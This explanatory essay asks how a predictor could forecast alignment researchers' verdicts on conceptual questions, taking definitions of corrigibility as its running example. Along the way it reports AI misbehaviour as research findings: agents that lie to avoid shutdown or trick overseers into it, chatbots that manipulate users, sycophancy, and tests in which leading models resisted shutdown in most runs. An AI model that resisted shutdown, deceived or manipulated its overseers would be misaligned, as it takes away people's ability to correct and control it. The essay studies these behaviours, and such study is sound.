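# Forecasting Alignment Researchers' Judgments to Answer Conceptual Alignment Questions

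## Conceptual alignment questions and the two ways to ask a predictor

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers study misalignment, which Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes as AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Much of this work is experimental and some of it is mathematical, but researchers also face questions that no experiment or proof will settle, such as whether a proposed definition of a safety property is any good. One idea is to build a predictor that people have reason to trust, ask it what alignment researchers would conclude about such a question, and use the forecast in place of an answer.

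### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is a good test case. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers and does not work against them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* because they expected most goal-directed systems to lack it. If an agent maximises some measure of success U, and its programmers decide that U was a mistake and try to replace it, the replacement scores badly by U. The agent therefore has an incentive to stop them, and perhaps to deceive them until it can. Shutdown also scores badly by U, so the agent has an incentive to resist that too.

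On their account, a corrigible system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems, so it may build only corrigible ones.

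To study this mathematically, Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets its ordinary reward if nobody pressed the button, and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody did. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary reward is 10, the chance of a press is one in two, and the agent can tell a lie that lowers its ordinary reward by 1 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. With a shutdown reward of 2, the agent's expected reward is 6 if it is honest and 8.3 if it lies, so it lies. With a shutdown reward of 30, its expected reward for honesty is 20, but a trick that lowers its ordinary reward by 1 and raises the chance of a press to nine in ten brings that to 27.9, so the agent tricks the programmers into shutting it down. Soares and colleagues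 proved general versions of both results.

They could not prove that they had the right list of requirements. They wrote that they were "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails", and other authors have revised the list since. One point of disagreement is whether an agent may bring about its own shutdown. The 2015 requirements for the button forbid it, because an agent that wanted to be switched off might do harm in order to provoke its programmers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the requirements and keeps this prohibition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it, because its author does not assume that encouraging shutdown is bad when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Both sides have sensible arguments, and it is hard to see what theorem would prove one of them correct.

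### What makes a question conceptual

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call questions like this one conceptual. A conceptual question has neither a realistically accessible ground-truth answer nor a widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this definition, as do questions about whether a formalisation faithfully represents an intuitive concept. Cooper and colleagues take this last form of question from the theory of voting, and it fits corrigibility exactly.

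A single topic can raise mathematical, experimental and conceptual questions. Whether an agent with a low shutdown reward will give something up to keep its shutdown button from being pressed is a mathematical question, and the 2015 theorem answers it for the model Soares and colleagues used. Whether current language models resist shutdown is an experimental question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which some leading models resisted shutdown when a task was still incomplete. Whether the 2015 requirements adequately define corrigibility is a conceptual question.

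Proofs and experiments bear on that last question but don't settle it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a formal variant of corrigibility and prove that an agent with that property preserves human control, but someone still has to judge whether the variant is what people wanted. Similarly, an experimenter testing whether a model is corrigible must already have decided which behaviour counts as corrigible.

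In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes much the same distinction across alignment research as a whole, classifying work by how people evaluate it rather than by the skills used to produce it. People evaluate some work by whether a number went up. For what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, and whether the math is correct. The rest is conceptual research, where evaluators can't rely centrally on data or formal methods and have to think and argue until they reach a view. Einstein's work on relativity was conceptually deep, but it isn't conceptual research by this standard because other physicists could check it against predictions and calculations.

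A lot of alignment research is normal science on this scheme. For example, researchers train a model on insecure code and find that it becomes misaligned in other ways. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include formalising agency, identifying ways AI could become dangerous, and criticising safety approaches that nobody can test yet. A question can stop being conceptual. Some claims about deceptive AI systems began as pure theory and became testable as models improved. Carlsmith cares about whether the test is available by the time someone needs to rely on the answer.

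Carlsmith expects that reaching superintelligence safely will require a lot of conceptual work done quickly. Human researchers are slow and scarce, so handing such questions to a machine is attractive. But humans have a weak record of evaluating this sort of work, and their widespread disagreements tend to persist. Carlsmith still sees some value in that record, since people in analytic philosophy agree reasonably well on what counts as a good argument, even when they disagree about the big answers. Cooper and colleagues start from the same observation, so they collected expert ratings of arguments rather than of bottom-line conclusions. This somewhat weakens the case for forecasting what experts would conclude, because both sources trust experts least on conclusions.

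### The Scientist AI Predictor

An ordinary chatbot's answers are hard to trust on questions that nobody can check. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, developers train assistant models to please, which leads to sycophancy. For example, a user who hopes that a definition is adequate may be told that it is. A language model's internal probabilities do not help either, because they measure how likely a text is to continue in a certain way rather than how likely its claims are to be true.

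LawZero has proposed the Scientist AI as an alternative. Bengio launched the organisation in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true, without pursuing goals. In LawZero's example, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the claim that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

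The design begins with the training text, which the system sorts into two classes of record in a process that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular place and time. Whether such a record is true doesn't depend on whether the source was right. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it doesn't. It also describes a hypothetical internet full of posts saying the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text, with no later correction, would repeat the claim. For a model trained on the contextualized version, each post would be evidence mainly about the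 people who post such things.

Sorting alone would produce a system that is good at predicting what people say, so the training procedure must also include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever the data contain the communication act "author A wrote X". "X is true" is a latent variable, which nobody observes directly and the system has to infer from what it helps to explain. Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes further explanations, which might include A's motives or sources.

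Suppose the Predictor initially gives X a probability of one half, and that A writes X 60% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Learning that A wrote X then raises its probability to two thirds. If A were equally likely to write X whether or not it was true, the probability would stay at one half. With many authors, the hope is that a single underlying fact will explain what they all wrote more simply than a separate explanation for each author.

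The number that comes out is an approximation to a Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after one starts from a prior and takes account of all the evidence. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where y is the statement in question, x is any context supplied with it, P_0 is the prior over ways the world might work, and D_n is the set of n contextualized records. The Predictor's own answer, Q(y | x), should come as close to P_n(y | x) as the available computing power allows. The objective that training minimises reaches zero only when the two agree on every query. This is also what Bengio and colleagues mean by an honest answer: prior and evidence fix it, and nobody's wishes enter. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong, if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

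Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must not reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause in the world. A Predictor trained this way can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it has no incentive to make its predictions come true, like the footballer in LawZero's example who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

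Bengio and colleagues' proposal specifies requirements for contextualization but no completed algorithm. Their argument for the Predictor's accuracy assumes that facts about the world will usually play a central part in the best explanations of what people say, that the Predictor will read statements in the intended sense, and that with enough training its answers will converge on the posterior. They call the first two modelling and engineering premises and want them tested in any real implementation. LawZero says it is still building the system. The design also rules out starting from a pre-trained language model, so today's chatbots are not early versions of the Predictor, and evidence about how well they forecast researchers' judgments applies to it only by analogy.

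### The direct query and the surrogate query

Suppose a trustworthy Predictor existed, and a researcher wanted to know whether to build on a written definition of corrigibility. The researcher could make a direct query, which asks for the probability that a claim about the definition is true, or a surrogate query, which asks for the probability that named experts would judge the claim true.

| | Direct query | Surrogate query |
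|---|---|---|
| Statement given to the Predictor | "This definition of corrigibility is adequate." | "Asked on 1 June 2027, most of these twelve named researchers will judge this definition of corrigibility adequate." |
| What would make it true | The adequacy of the definition | The answers the twelve give that day |
| Determinate truth value | Open to dispute | Yes, if someone puts the question to them |
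| How to check the forecast afterwards | No agreed method | Count the answers |

The Scientist AI is designed to answer direct queries, but the word "adequate" is a problem in this one. The Predictor accepts only valid statements, which assert a property of the world that is either true or false. Bengio and colleagues say that "Red is the best color" is not valid because it expresses a preference, even though it has the grammar of a claim.

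The statement that the definition is adequate could fall on either side, depending on what "adequate" means. If it means that any agent satisfying the definition will let its programmers switch it off, the statement is determinate and might even be provable. If it means that the definition is good enough to organise a research programme around, the statement may partly express the speaker's standards. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to express any remaining ambiguity of this sort as uncertainty in its answer. That seems the right policy, but a researcher who gets an answer of 0.5 cannot tell from the number alone whether it reflects thin evidence about the definition or a vague word in the question.

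The surrogate query avoids the difficulty using an approach that Bengio and colleagues take for a different purpose. They consider the objection that contextualization requires taking a side in philosophy, because it must assume either that contested empirical and moral claims have truth values or that they don't. They reply that the dataset stores such claims in the form "agent A asserts x", which is true or false even if x has no truth value. People who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true still agree that someone either said it or did not. Likewise, researchers who disagree about whether adequacy in the corrigibility question is a matter of fact or of taste can still count the votes of the twelve.

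The reply covers things that people have actually said. The result of a vote scheduled for a fixed date will be just as determinate once the vote takes place. The case is less clear if nobody will ever hold the vote, because the truth of a statement about its result then depends on what would have happened. Some surrogate queries are of this type.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that where contested claims do have truth values, the Scientist AI is not guaranteed to converge on the moral truth, any more than human scientists are, and that their accuracy argument offers guarantees only for determinate claims. Subject to its assumptions, the argument therefore covers the surrogate query about the twelve researchers, but it covers the direct query only if "adequate" is read in a way that makes the claim determinate.

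The direct query can still be partly useful. Given a fixed prior and dataset, "the posterior probability of X is below 0.7" is a determinate mathematical claim, even when nobody can observe X. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor can get such claims right with enough computation. If so, a direct query could reliably report how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the definition is adequate. But this helps only if there can be evidence for that claim, so it won't do much to reassure a reader who doubts that the claim has a truth value.

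The surrogate query conflicts with the purpose of the design. The design treats "X is true" as a latent variable in order to get past human opinion to the facts behind it, and Bengio and colleagues remark that a query phrased as a communication act would reveal only what a human would say. To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of the system should refuse questions about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesise a drug. A question about how twelve researchers would vote seems to fall into this category, so it might need an exemption or access to a version without that filter.

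Still, the surrogate query has one large practical advantage, which is that somebody can find out whether the forecast was right. How much this is worth depends on the link between the experts' verdict and the thing they are judging. If adequacy is a fact at all, the rules of probability connect the two answers:

P(experts approve) = P(approve | adequate) × P(adequate) + P(approve | inadequate) × P(inadequate).

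Suppose the Predictor returns 0.75 for the surrogate query. That forecast would be accurate if the definition had a 75% chance of being adequate and experts approved 90% of adequate definitions and 30% of inadequate ones. It would be equally accurate if experts approved 75% of all definitions regardless of quality, but then it would carry no information about corrigibility. So even if the Predictor forecasts the experts perfectly, the usefulness of the surrogate query depends on how much alignment researchers' judgments reveal about the question they were asked.

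## Writing the question about experts and scoring the forecast

To put a surrogate query to a predictor, someone has to choose a definition for the experts to judge and say what concept it is supposed to capture. Shutdown instructability, Carey and Everitt's variant of corrigibility, is a good candidate because it is short, it comes with proofs, and they are open about its shortcomings. It should capture corrigibility as Soares and colleagues described it informally in 2015.

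### The definition under judgment

Carey and Everitt work with the example of a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or it could receive the request and open a new chat window anyway. Let H = 0 mean that the person asks for shutdown, and S = 0 that the system really does shut down, along with any subagents. U measures how well things turn out for the person, with zero as a neutral level. A policy π, meaning the agent's full plan of action, is shutdown instructable if it satisfies all of these conditions:

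- Obedience: P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that someone sets the request by hand, so the agent has to shut down even if the request comes in a situation where the person would never normally make it.
- Vigilance: if E^π[U | I] < E^π[U_{S=0} | I], then H = 0. Here I is what the person knows and U_{S=0} is how things would turn out after a shutdown. In words, the person asks for shutdown whenever they should expect to do worse by letting the agent carry on. The agent has to ensure this with probability one.
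- Caution: E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down must not leave the person below the neutral level. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

The question "Is this an adequate definition of corrigibility?" combines several questions, and experts don't need to vote on all of them.

Carey and Everitt prove some of this. They show that a shutdown-instructable policy never leaves the person below neutral in expectation. When shutdown would be better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good. The policy therefore does at least as well as an immediate shutdown, and caution means that an immediate shutdown has a value of at least zero. Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction. Roughly, this means that if the person came to want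 something different and changed their requests to match, they would still do at least as well as by switching the agent off, provided the change didn't make them less vigilant.

A later proof shows that Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability does not match the original concept. Soares and colleagues also gave a formal list of desiderata for the shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that in a one-round game, some policies satisfy every desideratum that applies to a single round but still have negative expected value for the human. By Carey and Everitt's theorem, no such policy can be shutdown instructable, so their definition is provably stricter than the formal desiderata on this point. The proof does not settle whether the extra strictness is a fault.

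Other parts can be tested on cases. Shutdown instructability is defined by the agent's behaviour and its consequences, so applying it doesn't require looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises anything. A chatbot that does as it is told and doesn't manipulate its user passes, as it should. Another chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It fails, which also seems right, even though it shuts down whenever that would be best. Cases where the agent does a lot of good are more awkward. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates a human into giving it more computing power. It can pass because a vigilant human has no reason to shut it down, but it plainly breaks the 2015 rule against manipulation.

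Experimenters can also test real systems, but the results raise questions of interpretation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the prompt explained how to shut down. These results don't settle whether an unclear notice of a coming shutdown counts as a request, which would make a model that ignores it disobedient.

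The proofs and the cases leave some questions to judgment. One is whether the definition should be allowed to permit manipulation about things other than shutdown. The 2015 list requires that an agent not *attempt* to manipulate, which concerns intentions, while the new definition covers only behaviour, and it's debatable which a good definition should cover. Shutdown instructability is also a joint property of an agent and a particular human, so an agent could have it with one user but not another. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it directly and would have much less need for instructions.

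It makes sense to ask the experts only about this remaining part, because a high forecast on a question that covers everything might mean little more than that the theorems are correct. But researchers can agree on every separate point and still disagree about the definition as a whole, because they weigh the points differently. A question-writer who wants an overall verdict therefore has to ask for it and include the settled parts as background.

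### Specifying the panel

A panel verdict is the aggregated judgment of a specified group of experts under specified conditions, so a forecaster can't sensibly predict it until someone has written those conditions down. A full version of the query might read as follows.

On 1 June 2027, at least seven of the twelve researchers on the attached list will answer yes to this question: "Shutdown instructability permits an agent to manipulate its overseer about matters other than shutdown, as long as the overseer still benefits on balance. Is shutdown instructability still an acceptable definition of corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues described it in 2015?" Each researcher will first have spent four hours reading the attached papers, alone and without seeing any forecast.

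Changing any of these conditions gives a different question, and sometimes one with a different answer.

| What the query fixes | Setting in the example | Another setting, and what the query would then be about |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Twelve named researchers who have published on shutdown | Twelve engineers who deploy AI assistants: whether practitioners could use the definition |
| Materials | The 2015 and 2023 papers and the wording above | The bare definition: whether experts spot the manipulation problem unaided |
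| Time | Four hours each | Ten minutes each: first impressions |
| Discussion | None | A day of debate: where the group ends up, which may depend on who argues best |
| Response scale | Yes or no | A rating from 0 to 100: how good the definition is, with no cut-off for "good enough" |
| Aggregation | At least seven say yes | The mean rating: strong enthusiasm from a few can outweigh a lukewarm majority |
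| Date | 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2030: the verdict after three more years of papers |

The same ratings can produce opposite verdicts under different aggregation rules. Suppose the twelve rate the definition from 0 to 100, and their ratings are 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 45, 45, 40, 40, 40, 35 and 35. The mean is 60, so the panel approves the definition if the rule is that the mean must exceed 50. The median is 45 and only five of the twelve ratings are above 50, so the panel rejects it under a majority rule. Even a forecaster who predicted every rating correctly would have to give opposite answers to the two versions of the question. The exact wording matters too. Requiring "at least seven" approvals makes a six–six tie a rejection, but it also counts anyone who doesn't take part as a no, which the question writer may not want.

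Choosing the panel is harder, because people who have published on the subject already judge by different standards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* objects that approaches like Carey and Everitt's assume access to an explicit human utility function, which limits their practical use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* considers only whether an agent will shut down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and sets aside deception, repair and the preservation of safety measures. A researcher with that aim may not care much about a chatbot that nudges its user's mood, though one who works on manipulation presumably will. A panel drawn mostly from one of these groups would therefore judge whether the definition suits that group's purposes, and a forecast of its verdict would have the same limitation even if the query never mentions purposes.

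The date in the question also matters, because it determines which arguments the experts would have seen. The proof that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent came out two years after Carey and Everitt's paper, so a panel in 2023 would have judged without it. If the question is dated well into the future, the predictor has to guess which arguments will have appeared by then. That forecast may be more useful than a forecast of the present verdict, but it will be vaguer.

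The question is still as conceptual as before, because the twelve experts have to think about manipulation and intentions and decide what they believe. But the specification leaves that difficulty to them, so it no longer prevents anyone from checking the forecast.

### The Brier score

A forecaster now gives the query a probability f. When the panel has voted, set o = 1 if the statement turned out true and o = 0 if it turned out false. The Brier score is the squared gap between them:

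B = (f − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625 if the panel approves and 0.5625 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. To see why, suppose the forecaster believes that the panel will approve with probability p, but is free to report any f. The expected score is

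p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on f. The term before it is zero when f = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and any exaggeration worsens that score by the square of its size.

Plausible alternatives lack this property. Suppose the score were the distance |f − o|, and the forecaster believed p = 0.7. The expected score would be 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f, or 0.7 − 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. A model trained on this score would learn to round every forecast to 0 or 1, and a researcher could no longer tell which questions the model found uncertain.

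Some current work on conceptual questions uses plain distances between predicted and actual scores. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a dataset by Cooper and colleagues of 763 critiques of 287 argumentative positions. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, and a language model reads the position and the critique and tries to predict the seven scores. Half of the model's loss is the distance from the rater's score for overall quality, a fifth is the distance for centrality multiplied by strength, and the rest covers clarity, correctness and two lesser qualities. If the rater found the critique unclear, only overall quality and clarity count, with equal weight.

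Plain distance is defensible there because the target is a graded rating, and the guess that minimizes expected distance is the median of the model's distribution over possible ratings. But the forecast doesn't include the model's confidence, and the "panel" is a single reference rater. The original prompt wasn't public, so the experimenters wrote their own. They warn that their losses therefore can't be compared with the earlier ones, and they use them only to compare models given the same prompt.

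When panel verdicts are yes or no, developers can train a model by gathering questions that panels have already answered, having the model state a probability for each, and adjusting it to lower its average Brier score. The Scientist AI's Predictor would instead learn by approximating a posterior over everything in its dataset, including the panel's votes, which enter as communication acts. The Brier score is better treated as a test of the Predictor than as its training target.

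A score can only be interpreted against a baseline. If panels approve 60% of the definitions they see, a forecaster who always says 0.6 will average a score of 0.24. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, but the forecasts don't distinguish good definitions from bad ones. A model that averages 0.23 on the same questions has learned only a little about how to tell them apart.

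The forecast is scored against the panel's vote. A forecaster who privately considers the definition hopeless, but thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the panel will like it, therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.8, which is the answer a surrogate query is meant to elicit.

### Random auditing

A panel like the one above takes 48 hours of expert time per question, so forecasting saves no expert time if the panel must answer every question before the forecasts can be scored. Random auditing avoids this. The organisers collect and lock forecasts on a long list of questions, draw a few of the questions at random, send only those to the panel, and score the forecasters against the panel's answers.

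With 1,000 questions and 20 audits, the experts work for 960 hours instead of 48,000. The incentive for honesty survives because nobody knows in advance which questions the organisers will draw. If each question has a probability q of being in the draw, its expected contribution to the forecaster's score is

q[(f − p)² + p(1 − p)],

and the best report is still f = p, however small q is. The strength of the incentive does shrink, though. With q at 2%, a human forecaster paid by results has a fiftieth of the reason to think hard about any given question, unless the organisers make the payments fifty times larger.

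Because the audited questions are a random sample, they also give an unbiased but rough estimate of accuracy on the rest. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 20 audits has a standard error of about 0.045. A model whose true average is 0.20 would then be hard to distinguish from a forecaster who always answers 0.5. Four hundred audits would reduce the standard error to 0.01 but take 19,200 expert hours.

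Rare but serious mistakes are a bigger worry. Suppose ten of the thousand forecasts are badly wrong, and those ten are the ones that would make a research programme fail. A random audit of twenty forecasts misses all ten about 82% of the time. The organisers can improve the odds by auditing important questions more often and dividing each audited score by its probability of selection, so that the total remains an unbiased estimate for the whole list, but they need to know which questions are important before they have the answers.

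Random auditing also works only if the organisers could send any question on the list to the panel. A question about what experts would conclude after ten years of reflection can't be audited this way, and success on the audited questions is weak evidence of success on questions like it. Such questions come up again in the discussion of idealised panels.

### Learning slow judgments from quick ones

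Another way to save expert time is to use quick judgments to help predict slower ones. An expert's reaction after a minute is some evidence of what the same expert will think after a day. In a joint project between Oxford researchers and the research organisation Ought, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to build a testbed for this idea (*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, 2018).

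Volunteers recruited through social media did two tasks. In the first, they judged comparisons that call for a rough calculation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the second, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. For each calculation question, they gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it for another minute, and then had three more minutes to give a final answer. The limits for the political statements were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The calculation task produced 18,577 judgments from 619 people, and the political task produced 7,974 from 594.

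Evans and colleagues tested the algorithms on slow judgments held back from training, and measured the squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave. They repeated the test after removing most of the slow judgments from the training data, to simulate a project that could collect only a few.

| Method | Political statements | Rough calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
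| Best algorithm, all slow judgments available in training | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best algorithm, most slow judgments removed | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Predict the average response to true or to false statements | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The best algorithm reduced the error of a constant 50% guess by 29% on the calculations but by only 10% on the political statements. With few slow judgments to learn from, the improvements fell to 19% and 7%. These results give some support for using quick judgments. However, the method that did best with all the data was a regression that pools everyone's answers to the same question. It ignores who is answering and what the question says, so it cannot predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet. That makes it unsuitable for conceptual alignment questions, where the reason for forecasting researchers'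 judgments is to avoid having to ask them.

In the row for the true answer, an algorithm that knew the truth and predicted that people would state it with certainty did much worse than one that always said 50%, because people hedge and are sometimes wrong. It did far better when it predicted the average probability people gave to true statements or to false ones, whichever applied. So even on factual questions, a system that was excellent at direct queries could still be poor at surrogate ones until it learned how its panel tends to respond.

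Evans and colleagues openly describe the dataset's flaws. The slow judgments were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, so there was little effect of deliberation to predict. Differences between people were hard to separate from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of the time to learn from the wording. Current models already know far more about what questions mean, but how well they predict alignment researchers' judgments needs to be tested separately.

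Still, the data are relevant to the time limit in a panel query. Many people started near 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other as they spent more time. An expert's answer after ten minutes may therefore be closer to 50% than the answer they would give after four hours. If so, quick polls would be informative mainly where experts are confident from the start, which they often aren't on conceptual questions. This pattern may not carry over, though, because four minutes of mental arithmetic is very different from four hours spent on a definition of corrigibility.

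The project did include a closer task, in which Evans and colleagues asked researchers to rate machine learning papers by how useful they were for their own work. This question has no answer key, but they couldn't get enough volunteers. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project's web page, describes the aim as a system that stays calibrated on material unlike anything in its training and recognises when material is unfamiliar. A new conceptual question is material of this kind, and none of the reported results test whether a system can do this.

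### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

A 2019 experiment on the forecasting platform Foretold was closer to the surrogate query. Human forecasters predicted the judgments of one researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who had a reputation for checking the claims in non-fiction books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and a general claim about the book's reliability, then spent three minutes on a first estimate for each.

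The forecasters then predicted what Van Nostrand would think of each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. She would give her view as a probability distribution over how likely the claim was to be right, and they forecast the whole distribution. Nineteen forecasters came from a mailing list for people interested in forecasting, with ties to the effective altruism community. The organisers paid them according to how far they beat the group's average forecast. A random draw then selected eight of the ten claims, and Van Nostrand spent a total of six hours on them.

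The organisers used a logarithmic score, which is also proper and penalises confident mistakes more harshly than the Brier score. The group's average forecast scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored around −4, as if she had given about 5% to something that happened. By this measure, the group predicted her eventual conclusions better than she did at the outset. A second group, recruited from an online platform for paid tasks, also scored around −4. The comparison doesn't isolate forecasting skill, because the second group had less time and nobody had told them whose judgment they were predicting. It does suggest that forecasters do better when they know who the judge is.

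When the organisers priced everybody's time, the nineteen forecasters cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, and the same spending yielded roughly 73% as much information. Most of the gain came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a smaller group might have been more cost-effective. Cost-effectiveness would also change if the list had hundreds of claims and the same few audits. But this experiment audited eight claims out of ten, so it provides almost no evidence about whether forecasters stay careful when the chance of an audit is 2%.

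The forecasters' research could influence the verdict. Before judging, Van Nostrand read their comments to help her own research, with their probabilities and opinions removed but their sources and models left in. A persuasive article that a forecaster found could therefore shift both the forecast and her conclusion. She could see the forecasts themselves only after settling on an estimate, and she never changed one as a result, but some of the agreement may still come from shared reading. The organisers called the project only an exploration. They added the comparison group after the first results were in, and the sample was tiny.

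This is still the most encouraging of the early experiments for conceptual questions. One of the claims was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe. "Favourable" is about as vague as "adequate", but people who knew the judge still forecast the judgment well. However, the claims were historical, so the forecasters and the judge could look up the same laws and wages and reach the same view because of them. There are no such records to consult on whether a definition of corrigibility should mention intentions.

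Nobody independently checked whether Van Nostrand was right, either, and the calculation of value assumed that she was, on average. She later spent three more hours on each of two claims and reassessed the others from her notes a week later, and her answers held steady. This shows that she was a stable target for forecasters, though a panel on corrigibility may not be.

### Forecasters who predict one another

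The last design doesn't use an expert verdict. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong track records into separate groups and score each person by how close their forecast is to another group's median. Scoring doesn't require knowing the answer, so the method can be applied to questions whose answers are inaccessible.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other need a reason to report their honest views. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who gives a different number loses the prize.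 But suppose they all know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and they expect anyone else who does it to reach the same number. Then the only way to match that person is to do the modelling too.

They also give a more general model. A forecaster reports f, the truth is θ and the average of the other forecasts is m. Her payoff is

−a(f − θ)² − b(f − m)² − (cost of effort),

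where a is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake and b is the size of the prize for agreeing. Her best report is a weighted average of what she expects each of the two to be:

f = [a·E(θ) + b·E(m)] / (a + b).

If everyone's evidence is independent and unbiased, her own evidence is her best guess at both θ and m, so she reports it.

This depends on the evidence being unbiased. Suppose that all the forecasters have learned the same mistaken argument, which shifts their evidence by the same amount d without their noticing. They will then converge on θ + d, and their scores will be excellent, so no one could detect the error from the scores. Actual weather or oil prices eventually expose such an error in forecasts about them, but there might be nothing comparable to expose it on conceptual questions.

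Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten outcomes by the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that prizes would depend on squared error against the real outcome, a second group that they would depend on closeness to a panel of elite forecasters, and a control group that winners would be drawn by lot. On the main measure, a standardised error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored on the panel and −0.34 for the controls. The first two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and the group scored on the panel did better than the controls (p = 0.001). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored on the panel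 did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes, at −0.51 against −0.61 (p = 0.03).

So predicting a panel can motivate people about as well as predicting the facts, at least when the panel is likely to get the facts right. Participants had good reason to expect that of this panel, because its 17 members had earned their standing in earlier tournaments with checkable questions. The panel did have the lowest error in this study, at −0.87. Nobody has a comparable record on conceptual questions, so a forecaster has less reason to assume that the panel's view is the best-supported one. The prize scheme also wasn't strictly proper, because only the top five in each scored group won $100, which gives people in a field of more than 400 some reason to gamble on unusual forecasts.

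The other study used questions with no direct answer. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many American lives each of eleven COVID-19 policies and two combinations of policies would save if the government imposed it immediately. They were scored on how close their estimates were to the other team's. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

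That level of agreement is impressive, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. The forecasters' median estimate of total American deaths for 2020, with no change in policy, was 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000. Some of their policy rankings matched later research, which also placed a ban on gatherings of more than fifty people near the bottom. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single measure, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked, perhaps because real ones were less strict than the one in the question.

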